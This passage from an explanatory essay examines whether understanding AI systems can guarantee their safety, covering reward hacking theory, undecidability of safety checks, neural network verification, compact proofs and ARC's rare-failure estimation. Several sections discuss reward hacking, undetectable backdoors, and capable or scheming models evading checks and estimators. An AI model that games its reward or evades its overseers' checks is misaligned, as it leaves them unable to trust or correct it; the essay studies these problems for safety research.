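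These theorems hold whatever method of optimization the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat that method as a black box, but understanding it would not change the result. By studying the code, the designers could learn which path the robot will take through the possible states of the world, but under the second theorem every path ends badly. To prevent this, they would have to change the objective, restrict the robot or switch it off, and for that they need to know that the objective leaves out something valuable.

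The assumptions are demanding, however: the objective never changes, the robot pursues it to the limit, and nothing protects the attributes that the objective leaves out. If the robot kept those attributes constant, a suitable objective would be safe to optimize, because every gain in the measured score would be a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this hard to achieve, since the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

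### How demanding a safe measure is

An incomplete measure is not always harmful, so designers might hope to find simple measures that are safe to optimize. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is possible in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They call a measured reward hackable if one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, can earn more of it than another policy but be worse by the true standard. Otherwise the measured reward is unhackable, and raising it can never make the result worse by that standard.

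One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this reward is unhackable. But if the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen clean.

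A small change in what the owner wants can make a reward hackable. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, an equal reward for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable. The owner would now rather have the kitchen clean than the attic and the bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the robot earns more by cleaning those two rooms.

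A reward that passes this test can still fail if the robot may choose its actions partly at random. For example, the owner may value all three rooms equally but reward the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A robot that has a one-in-ten chance of cleaning the attic each day, and otherwise does nothing, earns an average reward of 0.1 a day. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns nothing, although its work is worth ten times as much to the owner.

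Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the system may follow any policy, including those that involve chance, a measured reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same holds among policies that earn close to the maximum measured reward. If the system can follow only a finite number of policies, there is always some unhackable reward that is neither the same for every policy nor equivalent to the true one. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

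A realistic reward can be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition without leading to disaster. They call the definition "arguably too strict" because it counts disagreements between measured reward and true value that a system is very unlikely to run into. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because there is a possible policy that solves climate change, which has a low measured reward and a high true value. A robot learning to wash dishes will not happen to find that policy. They also cite experiments in which other researchers optimized deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

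Later work uses a weaker definition of hackability. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a measured reward that correlates with the true one under that policy. The reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the base policy by the true standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to repair a reward and proves that the result is not hackable by this definition. So some guarantees are possible without a perfect measure. But a policy that does at least as well as the base policy can still be unsafe, especially if the base policy is dangerous.

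All of these definitions compare the measured reward with a true one. In a theorem, one can assume that a true reward exists, but the designers of a real system cannot look it up, and studying the network more closely will not reveal it.

### What a refusal circuit leaves open

The theorems also assume that designers know which quantity the system maximizes. With a trained network, they would first have to find out what it pursues, if anything, which interpretability might help them do. But Barez and colleagues point out that these methods do not show what a system should pursue. Researchers who understand the circuit a language model uses to refuse requests can audit it and intervene in it, but they do not learn from it what the model should value or whether its refusals reflect what people want. According to the survey, researchers generally leave those questions to other methods, such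 as training on human feedback, and use mechanistic methods for verification and control.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines a biology question that 90% of people ask for good purposes and 10% for bad ones. A developer with complete control over the model's refusal circuit could make it answer everyone or no one. The better choice depends on how much harm the 10% could do and how much the other 90% would lose without an answer, and the circuit contains no information about either. Barak suggests relying less on refusal and more on detecting and investigating dangerous use.

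### How much of a standard designers need

Guaranteeing that a system will not cause a catastrophe requires a much less detailed standard than guaranteeing that it will behave well, and designers may already have one that is good enough. For example, people can see that extinction would be a catastrophe without a complete theory of human values.

The delivery example supports this. Suppose the company cannot say how much rest is worth but requires at least three hours of it. The program then stops at (7, 3), where the true value is 4.38, only about 2% below the best possible. This crude limit prevents nearly all of the loss, though the company has to realize that rest matters before it can set one. Skalse and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation of their definition, in which a disagreement between two rewards counts only if the true values differ by more than some margin. If the margin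 were the size of a catastrophe, many hackable rewards might be acceptable. They also note that nobody had yet rigorously established the claim, made by Nick Bostrom and others, that even a slightly wrong reward could be catastrophic if the system seeks power.

This reply seems right about extinction, but it is weaker for the other half of the definition of catastrophe, a comparable loss of humanity's power over its own future. If governments let AI systems make more and more of their decisions because the decisions are good, it is unclear at what point people have lost that power. Designers could agree on every prediction about such a world and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Barak mentions that an AI might decide that a benevolent AI dictatorship is best for humanity. He clearly regards this as a failure, but someone who cared only about people's welfare might not.

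Barak proposes keeping such questions away from the AI. In his view, alignment means "robust reasonable compliance," not love of humanity. An AI should follow its specification precisely where the specification is clear. Elsewhere it should follow its spirit in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable, much as a jury applies common sense to a case that lawmakers did not foresee. It should do this even if hostile people supply part of its input. Barak compares the specification to a country's laws, which run to hundreds of thousands of pages and need courts to settle contradictions.

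The idea has a precedent in economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not just a result of poor engineering. Contracts between people also have gaps, which people fill with their community's shared sense of what is wrong. An AI would need some technical means of doing the same.

Reasonable compliance requires much less of designers than a theory of value does, but it rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. It also rules out an AI version of the abolitionist John Brown, since most people of his time did not share his view of slavery. Barak accepts this and would leave humans to write the rules and decide when to break them. The Petrov case is a problem for anyone whose main aim is to avoid catastrophe,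 because strict compliance might have caused one, though a better specification could require a system to distrust a single warning.

The proposal also does not settle who writes the specification. Barak concedes that someone could write one requiring maximum harm, and he relies on other defenses to make that survivable. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to make compliance reliable enough or how to find contradictions in a specification automatically. The standard for reasonable compliance comes from laws, written rules and juries, and designers could not derive any of these from a description of the network.

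Barak concludes that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment, but his reasons are different. He suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy, so that any description simple enough to understand will not be reliable enough for safety. He also observes that people already use rules and contracts to control corporations and complex software that they don't completely understand. He still sees uses for interpretability, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception.

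### Reading the goal and recognizing the harm

Designers without a complete standard can still reject a goal they can see is wrong. In the delivery example, anyone who cares about rest and reads the program will notice before it runs that rest does not appear in it. A trial that started at (1, 9) and stopped at (5, 5) would not reveal this, because it would show only improvement. If interpretability let designers read the goals of advanced systems this clearly, it would remove a large part of the danger, including the danger that a system conceals a hostile goal.

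Understanding a system would remove less of the danger from goals that sound fine than from goals that sound bad. An equal reward for every clean room looks sensible, but its safety depends on whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3 to the owner, who may never have considered this. Omissions are also harder to spot in a long list than in a short one. If the program leaves out rest, a reader has to think of rest to notice that it is missing.

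People often recognize harm that they could not have defined beforehand. In one version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and then leave the robot's objective alone, change it or switch the robot off. They can do this without writing down everything they value, as long as they know which attributes matter most to them at the moment. For example, at 1 hour of driving and 9 hours of rest, the true value rises by 0.5 per extra hour of driving and only 0.17 per extra hour of rest, so it is safe to let the robot increase driving for a while. At 5 hours of each, the two rates are equal, and people should stop it.

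This method guarantees improvement only under certain conditions. The robot must not waste resources. Otherwise, it could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its objective, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. It must change the world slowly enough for people to react between inspections, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. People must also be able to recognize how things are going, and they are likely to fail at this.

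Reviewers who understand how an AI system works may still disagree about whether its behavior is harmful. John Brown's contemporaries knew the facts about slavery, but a jury drawn from them could still have approved of it. If reviewers share a moral blind spot, more information about the system will not necessarily correct it.

Harm can also appear too late to serve as a warning. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose along with the measured one, then suddenly collapsed while the measured reward kept climbing. Wiener warned that human criticism of a fast machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." Designers who could correctly predict a system's long-term effects would not have to wait for the harm, but they would still have to choose the right effects to predict. For example, an accurate forecast of a website's revenue can leave out how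 the site affects its users.

Finally, a system's plans may be too difficult for its designers to judge. Wiener reported that machines that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer could in principle work out the machine's next move by hand and still not know whether it was a good one. In checkers, the programmer can find out from the result of the game. To judge a plan for reorganizing an economy or a power grid, the designers would need to trace its effects through the rest of the world, which a complete account of the AI system does not describe.

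To estimate how likely designers are to recognize a catastrophe, someone would have to estimate how often reviewers approve plans that lead to one. Reviewers' record with smaller harms is some evidence, but nobody has a record of how well they spot plans that would end humanity. Wiener saw the same difficulty with machines for fighting a nuclear war. He thought the machines would have to learn from games, because humanity would probably be gone before there was enough experience of real nuclear war to learn from.

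## Theorems on whether safety can be decided in advance

For many programs, designers who know exactly what the program must never do can carefully read its complete source code and tell whether it ever will. But mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that no single method answers such questions correctly for every program. These theorems bear on the second premise of the argument for sufficiency, that designers with a complete explanation of a system can predict its behavior.

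### The halting problem

Some programs eventually halt and others run forever. A program that counts to ten will halt, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number will not. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. Running the program gives the answer if it halts, but a program that is still running after a year might halt later.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. G loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. If G receives its own code, it therefore loops forever when H answers that it will halt, and halts when H answers that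 it will loop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare H to a library catalog that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. A book's author can make the catalog wrong by looking up the entry and then doing the opposite.

### From halting to forbidden actions

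Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses opening a safe to stand for any action that a program must never take. The argument below, which Pérez-Acle takes from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, shows that no checker can tell for every program whether it will ever open the safe:

1. Suppose there is a checker that reads the code of any program and always answers correctly whether that program will ever open the safe.
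2. Choose any program M and any input w.
3. Write a program P that simulates M running on w. The simulation happens entirely inside P, so nothing M does can open the real safe. If the simulation halts, P opens the safe.
4. P therefore opens the safe if M halts on w, and never opens it if M runs forever.
5. Run the checker on P. The answer reveals whether M halts on w. Since this works for every M and w, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

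The checker in this argument has all of P's code, including the code of M, and as much time as it needs. Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle as "computational, not informational," which means better tools for looking inside a system would not remove it.

For example, a short program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Anyone who can program can understand every line of it, but nobody currently knows whether it will ever open the safe. Testing reveals a violation only if it comes early. When Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, it got past 2 million without opening the safe. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million,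 opened the safe at step 1,001.

Programmers who read the Goldbach program have a complete mechanistic account of it but still can't predict whether it is safe. So the second premise of the argument for sufficiency does not follow from the first. The theorem rules out any single method of deciding safety that works for all programs, but it does not imply that the safety of any particular program is unknowable. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would show that this program is safe.

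In 1953, H. G. Rice showed that the problem extends beyond forbidden actions to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The proof again uses a program that simulates M on w, but when the simulation halts, the program goes on to behave like another program chosen in advance. If M never halts on w, the simulating program produces no output. The other program is chosen so that exactly one of it and a program without output has the property. Deciding whether the simulating program has the property would therefore reveal whether M halts on w.

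A procedure can decide properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, but safety depends on what the program does. Melo and colleagues imagine a judge function that approves or rejects each output given the input. They assume that the judge perfectly captures what people want, which sets aside the difficulty of writing a specification. Even with such a judge, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs.

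### Why no finite rulebook is complete

Pérez-Acle's own theorem concerns a gatekeeper who decides, from the code alone, whether to run the programs that an AI assistant writes. It rests on three assumptions:

- The programs are in a language that can express any computation, and they have unlimited time and memory.
- The rules depend only on what a program visibly does.
- Every verdict requires a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

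Under these assumptions, no two rulebooks, one listing permitted programs and the other forbidden ones, can both be complete and free of error.

Suppose the rule is that a program must never open the safe. Every program that breaks this rule can be certified as breaking it, because the certificate can state the step at which the program opens the safe. But no system of certificates can cover every program that obeys the rule, because no finite record of what a program has done settles what it will never do. The problem is worse for the rule that what a program publishes must not depend on a secret, and for the rule that it must eventually answer every request. For each of these rules, certificates cannot cover all the programs that obey it or all the programs that break it. A guarantee against catastrophe resembles the rule about the safe, because it claims that something will never happen.

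For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that the rulebook does not certify. The program searches for its own safety certificate and opens the safe only if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. Therefore no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can follow this reasoning and add the program to it, but the same method would then produce another safe program that the enlarged rulebook does not certify.

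A time limit makes the question decidable. If programs can run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and watch. But no method that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. Someone could write a program that runs the gatekeeper's method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. If the method finishes with time to spare, it gets this program wrong. Pérez-Acle tried eight checking methods against programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that simulated the program for the full time was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) similarly argues that powerful enough AI will show "irreducible" behavior, which people can learn only by running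 the system.

Most programs are much easier to check than these. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and found that about 1.6% of those that could be classified were unsafe. A 128-step test caught all the unsafe ones. Neither result transfers directly to an AI system, which is neither a short random program nor one that someone wrote to defeat a checker. The worst case matters most for a capable system that knows how its designers will check it and has a reason to evade the check.

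### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to an imagined AI system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code. Safety is again a property of behavior that some programs have and others lack. The paper's theorem is that no verifier can be infallible, complete (able to recognize every safe system) and fast enough to be practical all at once. A verifier that rejects every system, for example, never certifies a dangerous one, but it is not complete because it also rejects the safe ones.

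Another theorem in the paper covers systems that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. Under certain conditions, including that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether rewriting will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if designers know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine in advance whether the next version will be.

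This conclusion does not follow, and the paper's own example of such a rule is a counterexample. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule replaces it with a program that answers no input except possibly 0. The rule therefore makes every safe program unsafe. No algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe, but anyone who knows that it is safe also knows that the next version will not be.

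Under other rules, the next version's safety is undecidable even when the present version is safe. For example, the present version might harmlessly print a program's code, and the next version might simulate that program and open the safe if the program halts. So designers who let a system rewrite itself cannot count on a general method for certifying the next version. Whether they can certify it depends on which changes they allow.

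Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass a verifier's checks at every stage of its development yet be unsafe throughout. The verifiers in this proof see only how the system behaves on a finite set of inputs, so the system can behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a limit on testing, and designers who can read the code have more information than these verifiers.

### Programs built to be checkable

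The main reply to all these theorems is that they concern arbitrary programs, which designers do not have to build. For example, a program with no loops always halts. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a few components that have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that certainly have the property, even though no procedure can pick out every system that has it. They think this supports proposals to build provably safe AI from the ground up.

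Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for each input, so it always finishes. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a judge could in principle check the output for each one. It is therefore decidable whether the network always satisfies the judge, though the check would take far too long for large inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts can still be misaligned.

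The guarantee that a system will halt is also easy to lose. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. It isn't guaranteed to produce one, so developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens. If they run the model in a loop as an agent, which acts, looks at the result and acts again, they also have to limit the loop.

Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that stops the whole system. They also suggest giving the system an objective in which the penalty for continuing eventually outweighs any reward. The counter works whatever the model's objective is, but the second approach guarantees halting only if the system pursues the objective it was given, which is part of what the designers are trying to establish.

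Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. According to the paper, a self-modifying AI needs such a certificate because it may turn into a system that nobody has checked. This objection is serious for a system that can rewrite itself without limit, but much weaker when a company wants to release one network with fixed weights on known hardware.

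The reply helps only in part for trained systems. Designers can choose an architecture that ensures a network halts whatever its weights are. But training sets the weights, and most of what matters for safety depends on them. A network that is guaranteed to halt could still deceive its users, for example. Melo and colleagues recognize this, and they want research to focus on new architectures with built-in guarantees instead of relying only on mechanistic interpretability to understand networks after training.

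They do describe one guarantee that works for any network that halts, however its developers trained it. A judge checks each output before anyone sees it, and the system replaces any output that fails with a harmless one. Nobody has to understand the network. But someone has to write the judge, which brings all the difficulties of writing a specification. The judge also looks at only one output at a time, so it could approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole. And if the network is part of an agent that writes and runs its own programs, judging that code raises the gatekeeper's problem again.

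### Checking a finite network

A computer can check the small addition network by running it on every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4699.

Verification tools reason about whole ranges of inputs at once instead of trying them one by one. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which compute max(0, *x*). If *x* is positive, the unit is active and passes *x* on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on 0. For any fixed set of active units, the network only multiplies and adds, so standard methods can quickly determine whether any input that activates exactly those units breaks a given rule. But there can be up to 2^*n* cases for *n* units, which is about 10^90 for 300 units.

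Many of these cases may be impossible. Consider a network with one input *x* and two hidden units, one computing max(0, *x*) and the other max(0, −*x*). There are four combinations of active and inactive units, but the units cannot both be active, and they are both inactive only when *x* is 0. A verifier can skip the impossible case.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a tool that exploits this by splitting a problem into cases only when necessary. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Among other things, they proved that the networks would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away.

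But Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input violates the property, but no known method quickly finds such an input in every case. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for all other NP-complete problems. The result holds even for someone who knows every weight of the network. However, it concerns the worst case, and the networks people want to verify may be easier.

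Recent tools do much better than the worst case suggests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. It concluded that the property held in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The aircraft networks from 2017 are now a routine benchmark. Some of the original proofs took days, but the competition allows about two minutes for each problem.

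The 94% is weak evidence about large AI systems, though. People propose problems that the tools have some chance of solving, and many of the properties are modest, such as that a network will still recognize a particular picture if every pixel changes slightly. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies images. One benchmark uses transformers, as most language models do, but they have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and its designers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools could handle them. Another benchmark concerns chatbot safety, but the network it checks is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences after another model has turned them into numbers. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem."

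The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. In the longer term, the organizers want to require tools to produce a proof that others can check whenever they conclude that a property holds.

Cryptography sets a further limit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves under standard assumptions that, in a restricted class of networks, some properties can stay hidden even from anyone who has all the weights.

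### Refusing what nobody can certify

Pérez-Acle proves that it is enough for a gatekeeper to have a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The list may omit other safe programs, so the gatekeeper does not have to classify every program correctly. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. It admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have been harmless.

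This policy can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple kind and admitted only those that contained no forbidden action. This excluded every unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five.

The theorems therefore rule out a universal checker, which would clear every safe system and no unsafe one, but they allow a guarantee for a particular system that its designers have built to be checkable. The fourth premise of the argument for sufficiency also lets designers refuse to deploy a system. If they release only systems they have proved safe, undecidability adds no risk, though they may have to withhold some safe systems.

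But a complete account of a system may not give them the proof. They could read the whole Goldbach program in a minute and would still have to withhold it, yet they could safely release a million-line program that has no way of opening the safe.

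## Proofs that turn understanding of a network into a guarantee

Understanding a network can still help, because it might make a proof about the network much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough that they could compare what they proved with the truth.

### The largest of four numbers

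The researchers trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

The network divides its attention among the four numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets the most attention. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to their shares. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

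Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible sequences. Each proof has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this type, never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that calculation on one particular network. The record is by far the longer part, so they measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the record.

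A brute-force proof, like the one for the addition network, runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. Here there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 input sequences, and the proof takes about 140 trillion operations. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, the proof would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3.

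Knowing the mechanism makes it possible to check far fewer cases. For example, in the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, the network has to pick out 50, and 10 and 30 are distractors. Because the network's output is built from a weighted average of what it copies, two different distractors can do no more harm than two copies of the worse one. If the network is right on 10, 10, 50, 20 and on 30, 30, 50, 20, it must also be right on 10, 30, 50, 20. The proof therefore only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

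Even shorter proofs check only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third, which can make the guarantee much weaker than it needs to be. Suppose one part of a network contributes −*y* to a score and another contributes +*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the worst case for each part, −10 for the first and 0 for the second, shows only that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this problem by moving terms that depend on the same number into the same part, which on average doubled the accuracy they could prove. They knew which terms to move because they understood how the network works.

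| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

Across the 102 proof strategies tested, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, even though they used more understanding of the network. The bounds were weaker because every explanation leaves something out, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever is left out. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter when the explanation more closely matched what the network does.

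In this experiment, understanding the networks made possible a guarantee that brute force could not provide. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, where brute force is infeasible, the cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. That bound would be weak for a system whose errors could be catastrophic. Even with four numbers, the cubic proof cannot rule out errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, while the average network gets about 13,000 wrong. The specification was also uncontroversial, because the task has an undisputed right answer.

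### Small errors that might add up

The shortest proofs ran into a problem that Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Part of a network's computation follows no pattern that anyone can describe, so it looks like noise. The noise usually does little harm because errors in different directions mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all point the same way.

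Suppose each value in a layer is the sum of 100 values from the layer before, and each of those is off by 1, up or down at random. The sum will typically be off by about 10, but it could be off by 100. After three such layers, the typical error is about 1,000 and the worst case is 1,000,000.

Something like this happened in the networks that find the largest number. Their attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. One component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. But multiplying out the tables takes computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each table first and calculating how badly the errors could combine. The bound they got was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established practically nothing.

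They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small, or at least none that people could follow. If they are right, designers could know every weight in a network and the purpose of every part that has one, and still have no proof short enough to carry out. But they also expect bounds to improve as explanations improve, and they see the difficulties with proofs as difficulties in understanding networks. Experiments on one-layer networks cannot settle how much of a large model is noise of this kind.

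The networks in this study also lacked the layers of neurons that do much of the computation in a language model. Yip and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, studied such a layer in networks that do clock arithmetic. They explained that the layer approximates an integral, which is the kind of shortcut a compact proof needs. But these networks, too, have only one layer and do only arithmetic. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale, and they think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can.

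Compact proofs are useful even if they never work on large models, because researchers can use them to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising for this purpose and describe a case in which two groups of researchers produced plausible but incompatible explanations of the same network. If one explanation gives a tighter bound than another from a proof of the same length, that is a good reason to prefer it.

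### Estimates instead of proofs

A heuristic argument deals with structureless errors by assuming that they cancel out, as random errors would, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. It gives an estimate, which can be wrong, rather than the guaranteed bound that a proof would give. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has described its work as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, hopes to use such arguments to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to find by testing.

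Very rare failures matter if a system acts often enough. Suppose it makes a billion decisions a year, and its designers want the chance of a catastrophe to be below one in a million per year. The chance per decision must then be below about 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody can run enough random tests to establish that.

*Competing with sampling* illustrates how understanding could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the chance of all three together by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can instead estimate each chance with about three million trials and multiply the results. But if the conditions are not independent, and a single cause can bring about all three, the real chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

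ARC first tried to estimate how often small language models produce rare outputs. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a method inspired by heuristic arguments beat random sampling but did not beat red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that cause such outputs. The researchers then moved to simpler networks with random weights, as Jacob Hilton of ARC explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. They conjecture that methods that use a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

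Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report their main success so far. An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before. The researchers wanted the average output of a given network over random inputs, without running any inputs through it. Their method works as follows:

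1. Describe the inputs by a few statistics, such as the mean of each value and how the values vary together.
2. Calculate how the first layer changes these statistics. The multiplication by weights is easy to follow, and the step that each neuron applies afterward requires an approximation.
3. Repeat this for every layer. The mean at the end is the estimate.

Keeping more statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method outperformed sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the advantage grows in proportion to the width for networks of fixed depth.

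These networks are untrained, however. The theorem concerns the average error over randomly chosen weights, so it allows large errors on networks with very unusual weights, such as trained networks. A hidden tendency to deceive would be a structure produced by training, so the assumption that unexplained parts behave like noise would be wrong about it.

Squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, is also too loose a standard for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares the problem to guessing how often a random combination opens a lock. If the true chance is one in a million, someone who guesses "never" without looking at the lock has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². But a designer who wants to rule out a catastrophe may care most about the difference between zero and one in a million.

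ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Training against an estimate rewards models that fool the estimator as well as models that are safe, so ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate even when a model works to fool it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether the explanations would reliably cover scheming without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details, since scheming may contribute nothing to a model's ordinary performance. An ARC researcher responded in 2026 that the answers had become much clearer in the past year, though not necessarily more comforting. Even with a good estimator, the plan would still need a specification, in the form of a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world.

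### A proof about what happens in the world

A proof about a network's outputs does not cover what happens when people or machines act on them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to cover both, using three components:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable.
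- **A verifier**, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that works with DNA sequences. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification sets a limit on the risk of harmful uses. The verifier checks each sequence against this limit, and a laboratory would make only those that pass. The guarantee might be a proof that harm is impossible according to the model, or a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. They also allow estimates that become reliable only with enough computation, but they do not accept ordinary testing.

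Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI, as long as the verifier and the world model together establish that its outputs meet the specification. People do have to trust the world model, and ideally they should be able to understand it, so the plan still requires them to understand the AI's surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention the opposite approach of making the AI's own way of choosing actions understandable and proving its safety directly. They suspect this is often harder because, for instance, the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. But the direct approach might be easier where the AI's surroundings are harder to describe than its behavior.

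### Replacing the network with code

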